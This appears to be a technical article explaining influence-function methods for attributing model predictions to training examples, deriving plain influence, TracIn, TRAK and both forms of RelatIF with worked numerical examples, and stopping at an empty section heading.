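# Influence methods for finding explanatory training examples: relative influence, higher-order influence and the stability of rankings

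## How influence scores work

Training data attribution methods trace a machine learning model's output back to its training examples by scoring each example's effect on that output. A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make the function do well on a set of examples. Researchers use the scores to explain predictions, to find wrongly labelled data and, more recently, to look for the origins of particular behaviours in language models. The best-known attribution methods are based on the influence function, which is the derivative of the trained parameters, or of the model's loss on a test example, with respect to the weight of one training example.

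The idea comes from statistics and is about fifty years old. A single outlier could shift a fitted regression line by any amount, and statisticians wanted to measure that effect. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972 and Hampel's work of 1974 supplied the derivative needed to do so, and Cook and Weisberg described the version for fitted models in 1982. The data sets were tiny by present standards (Cook and Weisberg used one with 24 observations and 10 parameters in 1980). Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to neural networks to explain individual predictions.

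### From retraining to a derivative

Every training example has some part in every prediction, so the question "which training examples produced this prediction?" is too vague to answer. The usual, more precise question is how the model's output would change if it were retrained without one particular example. This change is called the example's leave-one-out effect.

A model with parameters $\theta$ is trained on examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ is higher when the model does worse on example $z$, and the goal of training is to find the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples. The output to explain is usually the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$, which can be any example whose prediction someone wants to understand.

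Leave-one-out effects are easy to define, but computing the full set takes $n$ retrainings. For one of Koh and Liang's models, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, that would mean training 55,000 more models. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, add that for multilayer networks, determining the exact effect of even one example can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Some attribution methods still retrain on many different subsets of the data. Influence functions avoid retraining by using the gradients of an existing model.

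The shortcut starts from the fact that removing $z_i$ amounts to changing its weight in the average from $1/n$ to zero. Replace that jump with a nudge, and give $z_i$ the weight $1/n + e$ for some small $e$. The new parameters $\theta(e)$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(z_j,\theta) + e\,\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient, which is the vector of slopes in each parameter, equals zero. So for every small $e$,

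$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta(e)) + e\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta(e)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this condition with respect to $e$. Since $\theta(e)$ itself moves with $e$, the chain rule brings in second derivatives:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla^2\ell(z_j,\theta(e)) + e\,\nabla^2\ell(z_i,\theta(e))\right)\frac{d\theta}{de} + \nabla\ell(z_i,\theta(e)) = 0.$$

Now set $e = 0$. The large bracket becomes $H$, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The last term becomes $g_i$, the loss gradient of $z_i$ at $\theta^*$. That leaves $H\,\frac{d\theta}{de} + g_i = 0$, and therefore

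$$\frac{d\theta}{de} = -H^{-1}g_i.$$

One more application of the chain rule gives the test loss. If $g_{\text{test}}$ is the loss gradient of the test example, its loss changes at the rate $-g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$ as $e$ grows. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, flip the sign, so that a helpful example gets a positive score:

$$I(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

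With this sign, a positive score means that more weight on $z_i$ lowers the test loss. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign in their definition, so the same example has a negative influence there. Setting $e = -1/n$ estimates the effect of removing $z_i$ without retraining. The parameters move by about $H^{-1}g_i/n$, and the test loss rises by about $I(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)/n$.

Without the inverse Hessian, the score would only measure how well two gradients line up. $H^{-1}$ accounts for the effect of all the other examples. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, moving the parameters raises the loss on the rest of the data considerably, so $H^{-1}$ shrinks that part of the gradient. In flat directions, the same movement raises that loss very little, so a single example can move the parameters a long way.

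Koh and Liang show why $H^{-1}$ matters with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 is scored as helpful for a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore have a non-negative inner product. The full score identifies many 7s as harmful because the model treats them as very different from the test image. Their formula for this classifier also contains a factor that grows with the training example's own loss, so an example that the model fits badly has more influence on every test example.

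### A worked example with four numbers

The simplest useful example is a model with one parameter, $\theta$. Let the training data be 0, 1, 2 and 9, and let the loss be half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 3. There, the gradient for each point $z_i$ is $3 - z_i$ and the Hessian is 1, so removing $z_i$ should move the fit by about $(3 - z_i)/4$.

For the value 9, the gradient is $-6$ and the estimated move is $-1.5$, so the estimated new fit is 1.5. The actual new fit is the mean of 0, 1 and 2, which is 1. The table shows the same calculation for all four values, along with their scores for a test value of 0, whose gradient is 3.

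| Value removed | Gradient | Estimated fit | True fit | Score for test value 0 | Influence on own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.75 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.67 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | −6 | 1.5 | 1 | −18 | 36 |

The estimated move is exactly three quarters of the true one in every row, so the method ranks these examples correctly but underestimates each move. The estimates are too small because $H$ still includes the curvature of the removed example. Higher-order influence functions are meant to correct errors of this sort.

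Estimating the change in test loss adds a second approximation, which replaces the loss curve with its tangent. The score of $-18$ for the value 9 predicts that removing this value will lower the loss on the test value by $18/4 = 4.5$, from 4.5 to zero. The true new fit of 1 gives a loss of 0.5, so the actual drop is 4. The estimate therefore overstates the drop in loss, even though it understates the change in the parameter.

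The last column of the table is the self-influence of each example, its influence on its own loss:

$$I(z_i, z_i) = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Self-influence cannot be negative when $H$ is positive definite (when the average loss curves upwards in every direction). Dividing it by $n$ gives an estimate of how much worse the model would do on $z_i$ if it were trained without $z_i$. A high value marks an example that the model fits only because it was in the training set, and mislabelled examples tend to be of this kind. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes them as strong "proponents" of themselves.

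Koh and Liang tested whether self-influence helps find mislabeled emails in a spam dataset. They flipped the labels of a random tenth of the 4,147 training emails, then simulated a reviewer who checks emails in order of self-influence, highest first, and corrects any flipped label. The reviewer needed fewer checks to repair the data this way than by checking emails at random or starting with those with the highest training loss.

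The value 9 has by far the largest self-influence in the table. It also has the largest absolute score for every test value except 3, where all scores are zero. RelatIF is designed to correct this dominance of outliers.

### Assumptions, and what breaks them

The derivation assumes that $\theta^*$ is an actual minimum, so that the gradient condition holds at the start, and that the loss is twice differentiable. It also assumes that the Hessian is positive definite, so that $H^{-1}$ exists and the minimum shifts smoothly as the weight changes. The mean of four numbers meets these conditions, and so does logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters.

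A loss with a kink can make influence estimates inaccurate even for simple models. Koh and Liang tested a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose "hinge" loss is made of two straight pieces. The second derivative is zero along both pieces, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the kink, and the estimates were much too large. When they kept the same trained parameters but computed influence with a smooth curve in place of the hinge, the estimates again closely tracked the effects of actual retraining.

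Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point to two difficulties with applying the formula to deep networks. A network with more parameters than the data can pin down has many equally good minima, so $H$ can be singular, and there is then no single answer to how the minimum moves. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, which gives $H$ negative eigenvalues, and the formula then has no obvious meaning.

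The standard repair replaces $H$ with a better-behaved matrix. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values, and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss applied to those outputs:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top H_{\text{out}}\, J\right].$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_{\text{out}}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues.

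The Fisher information matrix $F$ is a similar matrix that comes from statistics. It is the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Grosse and colleagues stress that using the training labels instead gives a different matrix with worse properties. For a language model with the usual cross-entropy loss, $F$ and $G$ are equal. Barshan and colleagues write their scores as $g_{\text{test}}^\top F^{-1} g_i$.

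$G$ can still have eigenvalues of zero, and damping deals with those. Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal, so the score becomes

$$g_{\text{test}}^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i,$$

where $I$ without arguments is the identity matrix. In a direction where $G$ has eigenvalue $\mu$, the inverse now multiplies by $1/(\mu+\lambda)$, which is never more than $1/\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ is not innocent. A very small value lets the flattest directions dominate the score, while a value far above every eigenvalue makes the curvature irrelevant and leaves a plain product of gradients. Two people with the same trained network and different damping can therefore end up with different rankings.

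Using the damped Gauss–Newton matrix also changes what the score measures. Grosse and colleagues explain that the score describes how a network adjusts to extra weight on $z_i$ while a penalty keeps its parameters and outputs close to their original values. This adjustment is more local than retraining from scratch, and scores for deep networks can match the results of actual retraining poorly.

### Making it affordable

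Even when the Hessian is well behaved, its inverse is infeasible to compute for a large network. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters. A network with one million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

The solution is to avoid building the matrix. The score needs only the product $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$, which researchers call an inverse-Hessian-vector product. Once this vector has been computed for a test example, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product. Software can also multiply the uninverted matrix by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without building the matrix.

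LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, builds the inverse product out of many such cheap products. Write $v$ for $g_{\text{test}}$, start with $r_0 = v$ and repeat

$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small random batch of data and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $r$ settles down, then $r_j$ and $r_{j-1}$ are equal and the equation reduces to $\alpha(G+\lambda I)r = v$. So $\alpha r$ is the vector wanted.

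This iteration can take thousands of steps to converge. In a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - \alpha(\mu+\lambda)$. When $\alpha(\mu+\lambda)$ is 0.001, it takes about 4,600 steps to reduce the error to 1% of its initial value. Koh and Liang used 5,000 steps, averaged over ten repeats, for a digit classifier with only 7,840 parameters. In a large network, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each test example.

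Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, pays most of the cost once for the whole model. It approximates the matrix itself with something easy to invert. The first simplification is to ignore all interaction between layers of the network, which turns $G$ into a row of separate blocks, one for each layer. The second concerns a single block. A layer takes in a vector $a$ of $M$ numbers and multiplies it by a table of weights to give $P$ outputs, and for one input the gradient with respect to the weights is the product of $a$ with the gradient $d$ at the layer's outputs. K-FAC treats $a$ and $d$ as statistically independent, and the block then factors:

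$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[d d^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each.

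EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces its eigenvalues with measurements of how much the gradients vary along each eigenvector. Damping then just adds $\lambda$ to each measured value.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, conclude that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA in large models. Their argument does not fully support this, because it assumes that the true matrix and its approximation share the same eigenvectors and differ only in their eigenvalues, which nothing guarantees in a real network. LiSSA's truncation error also shrinks with more steps, while EK-FAC's error stays the same. EK-FAC's clear advantage is speed. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster, though they measured accuracy against the local, penalised adjustment described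 above, not against retraining.

That speed let Grosse and colleagues compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application had been to image models with 300 million. To reach that size, they scored only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

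Once the inverse product could be computed quickly, the gradients of the training text became the bottleneck, because searching the entire pretraining corpus would have taken as much computation as pretraining. One remedy was to pre-select the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses cases where a model has generalised from a passage with different wording. The other was to compress the vectors for many queries and hold them in memory together, so that each training gradient had to be computed only once for all of them. The search still covered only a fraction of the corpus, and passages with higher scores than any reported may well exist.

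### Two relatives: TracIn and TRAK

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, does without the Hessian. It uses checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_k)^\top \nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_k).$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th checkpoint and $\eta_k$ is the step size at that checkpoint. The score adds up how much the training steps on $z_i$ should have lowered the test loss. A positive score again marks a helpful example.

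TracIn's formula approximates the total drop in test loss over every training step that used $z_i$, which would be impractical to compute exactly. Summed over all training examples, the exact drops equal the total fall in test loss during training. TracIn therefore divides credit for the results of one training run among the examples, while an influence function estimates what would happen without an example. The two methods can disagree about duplicates. If a photograph appears twice in the data, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, so the leave-one-out effect of each copy can be close to zero even when the pair matters a great deal. TracIn gives credit to both copies. However, it uses a few saved checkpoints instead of the full training path, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this may make its estimates less accurate.

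TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, goes back to a matrix inverse but makes the matrix small. It takes as its output $f$ the log-odds that the model gives to the correct class, and treats $f$ as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. A random matrix $P$ squeezes each gradient down to a manageable length, $\phi(z) = P^\top\nabla f(z,\theta^*)$, in a way that roughly preserves inner products. With $\Phi$ for the table of all squeezed training gradients and $p_i$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label of $z_i$, the score from one model is

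$$\text{TRAK}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

TRAK computes influence in a linear approximation of the network. The factor $1-p_i$ gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, much as the loss gradient does in the original score. Park and colleagues point out that the formula also follows from the ordinary influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix.

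The full method averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and then sets the smallest scores to zero. Park and colleagues average because models trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave quite differently, and scores for training examples cannot explain differences that the data did not cause.

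## RelatIF: influence relative to an example's effect on the whole model

In the four-number model, the value 9 has more influence than any other value on almost every prediction. Neural networks also have training examples like this, such as mislabelled images, garbled sentences and rare cases that the model fits badly. An influence method may therefore return the same odd pictures to explain why a network classified one photograph as a cat and another as a lorry. Those pictures may really affect both predictions, but they explain little about either. RelatIF, which Barshan and colleagues proposed in 2020, divides an example's influence on one prediction by a measure of its effect on the whole model, so that an example doesn't rank highly just because it has a large effect on everything.

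### Why the same examples keep coming back

A plain influence score is a product of two gradients with an inverse Hessian between them. It can be large because the gradients point in similar directions or because one of them is very long. Only the direction is very informative about a particular prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set. To outrank an outlier, a relevant example may therefore need a gradient that aligns far better with the test gradient.

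Most of the extra gradient length comes from examples that the model gets wrong. In a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output for the labelled class has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. This size is 99 times as large for a mislabelled image with $p = 0.01$ as for a confidently fitted one with $p = 0.99$ (0.99 compared with 0.01). The derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters then widen or narrow that gap.

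Statisticians knew a version of this long before neural networks. *Influence Sketching* (2016), a paper on large regressions, repeats their rule of thumb that influence equals discrepancy times leverage. Discrepancy is the distance between an observation and the fitted model, and leverage measures how unusual its inputs are. The rule comes from Cook's distance, which measures how far all the fitted coefficients move when one observation is deleted. Neither factor depends on the test example, so an observation high in both will strongly affect many predictions.

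The inverse Hessian can further increase an outlier's influence. According to *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), an outlier's gradient may point along a direction in which the average loss is almost flat. $H^{-1}$ stretches gradients in flat directions, so the outlier's gradient can then have large products with the gradients of two very different test points.

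A short calculation shows how general the effect is. Suppose that the test example comes from the same inputs as the training data, with its label drawn from the model's own predictions. The average of $g_{\text{test}}g_{\text{test}}^\top$ is then the Fisher information matrix $F$. With $F$ in place of $H$, the mean squared score of a training example is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g_{\text{test}}^\top F^{-1} g_i)^2\right] = g_i^\top F^{-1} F F^{-1} g_i = g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i.$$

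The right-hand side is the self-influence of $z_i$, so an example's self-influence equals its mean squared influence on predictions in general. If one example has a hundred times the self-influence of another, its influence scores are typically ten times as large, whatever the test example.

The problem persists in larger models. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, computed influence for language models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that plain scores often ranked outliers with large gradients highest. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in image models, where the top-ranked images were often atypical or had a high loss.

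### Limiting the change in the parameters

Barshan and colleagues distinguish an example's global influence, its effect on the model as a whole, from its local influence, its effect on one prediction. In their optimisation problem, the weight of one training example can change by any amount that keeps the effect on the whole model within a fixed limit. The best explanatory example is the one whose reweighting changes the loss on $z_{\text{test}}$ the most within that limit.

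The simplest way to measure the effect on the whole model is the distance that the parameters move. Adding weight $e$ to $z_i$ moves them by about $-e\,H^{-1}g_i$ and changes the test loss by about $-e\,I(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)$. With an allowance of $\delta$, the problem is

$$\max_{i,\,e}\ \left|e\,I(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)\right| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \left\|e\,H^{-1}g_i\right\| \le \delta.$$

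Consider one example at a time. The change in test loss grows in proportion to $|e|$, so the best choice is to use up the whole allowance, which means $|e| = \delta/\|H^{-1}g_i\|$. Putting this value back into the objective gives

$$\delta\,\frac{\left|I(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)\right|}{\left\|H^{-1}g_i\right\|}.$$

The allowance $\delta$ is the same for every example, so it has no effect on the ranking. Dropping it and keeping the sign of the influence gives the score that Barshan and colleagues call $\theta$-RelatIF:

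$$R_\theta(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\left\|H^{-1}g_i\right\|}.$$

An outlier with a large gradient reaches the limit on parameter change after a small change in its weight. A typical example reaches it only after a much larger change in weight, and $\theta$-RelatIF compares the two examples' influence at that limit.

### Limiting the change in the loss

Distance in parameter space is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, because a short move in a steep direction can alter many more predictions than a long move in a flat one. Barshan and colleagues therefore give a second version, $\ell$-RelatIF, which limits the change in the model's losses instead.

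If the parameters move by $\Delta\theta$, the loss on an example $z$ with gradient $g_z$ changes by about $g_z^\top\Delta\theta$. The expected square of that change, again with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g_z^\top\Delta\theta)^2\right] = \Delta\theta^\top\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_z g_z^\top\right]\Delta\theta = \Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The change in loss has to be squared because the expected gradient is zero under the model's own predictions. Without the square, increases and decreases in loss would cancel out and the limit would never have any effect.

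With $F$ in place of $H$, the parameters move by $-e\,F^{-1}g_i$. Substituting this into the expression above turns the constraint into $e^2\, g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i \le \delta^2$. The largest permitted change in weight is now $\delta/\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i}$, and the same argument as before leads to

$$R_\ell(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top F^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i}} = \frac{I(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)}{\sqrt{I(z_i, z_i)}}.$$

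So $\ell$-RelatIF is plain influence divided by the square root of self-influence. Since self-influence is the mean squared score of a training example, this division gives every example a typical score of 1. An example then ranks high only if its effect on this prediction is unusually strong compared with its effect on other predictions.

The denominator's simple form depends on using the same undamped matrix throughout. With damping, the constraint would give $g_i^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}F(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$, which is smaller than the damped self-influence. The gap is small where the eigenvalues of $F$ are well above $\lambda$ and large where they are well below it. Choe and colleagues normalise by self-influence, which is simpler to compute.

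### Both scores are cosines

Any inner product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Applied to $\theta$-RelatIF, this gives

$$R_\theta(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\cos\left(g_{\text{test}},\, H^{-1}g_i\right).$$

The length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on the angle between the test gradient and the direction in which $z_i$ moves the parameters.

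For $\ell$-RelatIF, define a new inner product $\langle a, b\rangle_F = a^\top F^{-1} b$, with the length of a vector given by $\|a\|_F = \sqrt{a^\top F^{-1}a}$. Then

$$R_\ell(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \|g_{\text{test}}\|_F\,\cos_F\left(g_{\text{test}},\, g_i\right).$$

The ranking now depends on the angle between the two gradients themselves, in a geometry where $F^{-1}$ sets the lengths and angles.

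This inner product was already used as a measure of similarity, called the Fisher kernel. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) explains that two objects are similar in this sense if small changes to the fitted parameters would affect the model's fit to both in the same way. The paper illustrates this with a logistic regression that separates 1,200 red and green points in a square. An ordinary distance measure picks out the points closest to a chosen green point, while the Fisher kernel also takes account of their labels and their positions relative to the decision boundary. $\ell$-RelatIF ranks examples by the cosine in this kernel, whereas plain influence uses the raw inner product.

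Taking cosines discards all information about size. In the four-number model, the scores for the test value 0 were 9, 6, 3 and −18, and both forms of RelatIF turn these into 3, 3, 3 and −3. The model has one parameter, so gradients can point in only two directions, and every example on the same side of the mean gets the same score. RelatIF can separate examples only when the model has enough parameters for their gradients to point in different directions.

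The two denominators also treat flat directions differently. Suppose that $F = H$, and write $c_j$ for the component of $g_i$ along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu_j$. The squared denominators are

$$\left\|H^{-1}g_i\right\|^2 = \sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\mu_j^2}, \qquad g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i = \sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\mu_j}.$$

When $\mu_j$ is tiny, $1/\mu_j^2$ is far larger than $1/\mu_j$. $\theta$-RelatIF therefore gives flat directions much more weight in its penalty, even though moving along them barely changes the model's losses.

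### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian $H = \text{diag}(1, 4)$, so the average loss has four times as much curvature in the second parameter as in the first. Let $F = H$, and let the test gradient be $(1, 0)$. The training set contains an outlier with gradient $(3, 4)$ and a typical example with gradient $(1, 0.4)$.

Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides the second entry by 4. Ignoring the minus sign, the outlier moves the parameters in the direction $(3, 1)$ and the typical example moves them in the direction $(1, 0.1)$. The self-influences are $9 + 16/4 = 13$ and $1 + 0.16/4 = 1.04$.

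| | Outlier | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (1, 0.4) |
| $H^{-1}g_i$ | (3, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Plain influence | 3 | 1 |
| $\theta$-RelatIF | $3/\sqrt{10} = 0.95$ | $1/\sqrt{1.01} = 0.995$ |
| $\ell$-RelatIF | $3/\sqrt{13} = 0.83$ | $1/\sqrt{1.04} = 0.98$ |

Plain influence scores the outlier three times as high as the typical example, and both forms of RelatIF reverse the order. The test gradient has length 1 in both geometries, so the relative scores equal the cosines. The typical example's gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the test example's. Much of the outlier's effect is on the second parameter, which doesn't affect this prediction.

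The two forms can rank examples differently. Suppose the test example is an exact copy of the typical training example, so that the test gradient is $(1, 0.4)$. Ideally, the typical example would rank first, but plain influence gives it only 1.04 and the outlier 3.4. $\ell$-RelatIF ranks the typical example first, with 1.02 against 0.94. It always ranks an exact copy first, because no vector can have a larger cosine with $g_{\text{test}}$ than $g_{\text{test}}$ itself. $\theta$-RelatIF doesn't guarantee this, because it compares a gradient with a movement. Here the outlier's movement $(3, 1)$ is closer in direction to $(1, 0.4)$ than the typical example's movement $(1, 0.1)$ is, so the outlier ranks first, with 1.08 against 1.03.

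### Rescaling the parameters

That failure depends on the units in which the second parameter is measured, which ought to make no difference. Suppose that new parameters $\theta' = A\theta$ describe the same model, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. By the chain rule, gradients and Hessians become

$$g' = A^{-\top}g, \qquad H' = A^{-\top}HA^{-1}.$$

The inverse Hessian is then $AH^{-1}A^\top$, and in the plain influence score everything to do with $A$ cancels:

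$$g_{\text{test}}'^\top H'^{-1} g_i' = g_{\text{test}}^\top A^{-1}\,AH^{-1}A^\top\,A^{-\top}g_i = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

The same cancellation happens in self-influence, and with $F$ in place of $H$, so $\ell$-RelatIF does not change either. But the parameter movement becomes $H'^{-1}g_i' = AH^{-1}g_i$, whose Euclidean length depends on $A$. For this reason, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, weight errors in influence estimates by the Hessian, so that the result is the same in any linear coordinates. For the Fisher matrix, the transformation rule also covers smooth non-linear changes of coordinates, as *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) shows for a different kind of model.

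In the worked example, suppose we measure the second parameter in units half as large, so that its numerical value doubles. The movements become $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 0.2)$. For the copied test example, the $\theta$-RelatIF scores are now $3.4/\sqrt{13} = 0.94$ for the outlier and $1.04/\sqrt{1.04} = 1.02$ for the copy, so the change of units has reversed the ranking. These scores equal the $\ell$-RelatIF scores because the Hessian is the identity matrix in the new units, which makes the two definitions the same. We can therefore think of $\ell$-RelatIF as $\theta$-RelatIF in units where every direction has the same curvature.

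Many real networks allow this sort of rescaling because they use rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights and the bias that feed into such a unit, and halving the weights that lead out of it, does not change the network's outputs, but it can change how $\theta$-RelatIF ranks the training examples.

Damping weakens this advantage of $\ell$-RelatIF, because rescaling the parameters changes the rest of the matrix but not the term $\lambda I$. Very heavy damping makes the curvature irrelevant, and both forms then rank examples by the ordinary cosine between gradients. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* derives this limit for RelatIF.

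### The cost of the denominators

Plain influence needs one inverse-Hessian-vector product for each test example. RelatIF needs the same product for its numerator, but its denominator contains $H^{-1}g_i$, so it also needs one for every training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the method's biggest limitation and add that such products are often highly inaccurate in deep networks.

For a training set of 50,000 images, explaining one prediction would take 50,001 inverse products instead of one. If each took 5,000 steps of an iterative method such as LiSSA, the denominators alone would need 250 million matrix-vector products. Computing denominators only for the examples with the highest plain scores would save time but could miss the top RelatIF example, because an example with a short but well-aligned gradient can rank first under RelatIF and far down the plain list.

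The computation is manageable because block approximations such as K-FAC make each inverse product fast, and because the denominators do not depend on the test example. A single pass over the training data is therefore enough, and afterwards each example needs only one stored number. Barshan and colleagues precompute the denominators with block approximations. With EK-FAC, both denominators are weighted sums of squares once the gradient is expressed in terms of the stored eigenvectors, so the two forms take almost the same amount of computation.

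Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the 2020 experiments by Barshan and colleagues used either very small networks or only the final layer of a larger one, and they consider both choices problematic. The final layer receives only the features that earlier layers produce, so its gradients omit what those layers learned from an example.

Later researchers have applied relative scores to much larger models by compressing the gradients. As *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) notes, the gradient of a training example is the same for every query, so developers can store and reuse it. A full gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at half precision, far too much to keep for every passage of text. Choe and colleagues instead stored short projections of the gradients, which took 3.5 terabytes for a billion tokens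 of web text. The projections also make the matrix to invert smaller, and self-influence adds little computation.

They used $\ell$-RelatIF for their searches. For a Llama 3 answer about a product for manipulating dreams, the top result was a scientific article about inducing lucid dreams. Other searches returned text with no visible connection to the query, most often for Pythia-1.4B, a weaker model whose answers were sometimes incoherent. Normalisation is also still used for smaller questions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, divides by a gradient norm under EK-FAC to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating.

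### The 2020 experiments

The top-ranked examples from plain influence functions are often outliers or mislabelled. Barshan and colleagues found RelatIF's examples more intuitive. However, a random choice would also leave out most outliers, so the absence of outliers is weak evidence that RelatIF's examples explain the prediction.

Barshan and colleagues also compared RelatIF with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which retrieves the training examples most similar to the test input. This comparison is important for any method whose results people judge by eye, because examples chosen for similarity will tend to resemble the query. A similarity search needs no Hessian, so it can find similar-looking images with less computation than RelatIF. RelatIF's advantage has to come from its link to training. Its numerator estimates how the prediction would change if a training example counted for more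 or less, and a nearest neighbour may have almost no such effect if the model would have fitted the test image just as well without it.

Barshan and colleagues also applied the method to surnames, where a reader can compare the query with the selected names by spelling. They judged for themselves which selections were more intuitive, and they acknowledge the lack of a user study as a limitation. Hammoudeh and Lowd call demonstrations of this kind unscientific, because there is no correct answer to compare the selections with and people tend to see the resemblance they expect.

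### When the outliers are what someone wants

Barshan and colleagues also accept that plain influence may be more useful for debugging a model. If a mislabelled image is distorting hundreds of predictions, it helps the developer to see that image repeatedly. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* makes a similar case for using plain influence to find outliers and judge a model's reliability. $\ell$-RelatIF conflicts with this use because it divides by the square root of self-influence, the quantity Koh and Liang used to find mislabelled emails in their spam data. The division therefore penalises an example more heavily the more suspect its self-influence makes it look.

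A relative score also no longer estimates the effect of removing the example, unless the user multiplies it by the denominator again. This matters most for examples that the model fits almost perfectly. Their gradients are close to zero, so removing any one of them would change very little, yet RelatIF can rank them at the top based on gradient direction alone. Small numerical errors can greatly change the direction of such a short gradient, and the division magnifies those errors along with the signal. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that existing estimators overemphasise gradient size, but they warn against concluding that it is irrelevant, since it has a real and significant effect on training. RelatIF removes gradient size from the ranking altogether.

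## Other ways to normalise, and whether the chosen examples explain the prediction

RelatIF is one of several methods that keep the direction of a training example's gradient and discard its length. The methods divide by different quantities, so they differ in what else they discard. All of them face the difficulty that the training examples that resemble a prediction may not be the ones that affected it.

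### What each method divides by

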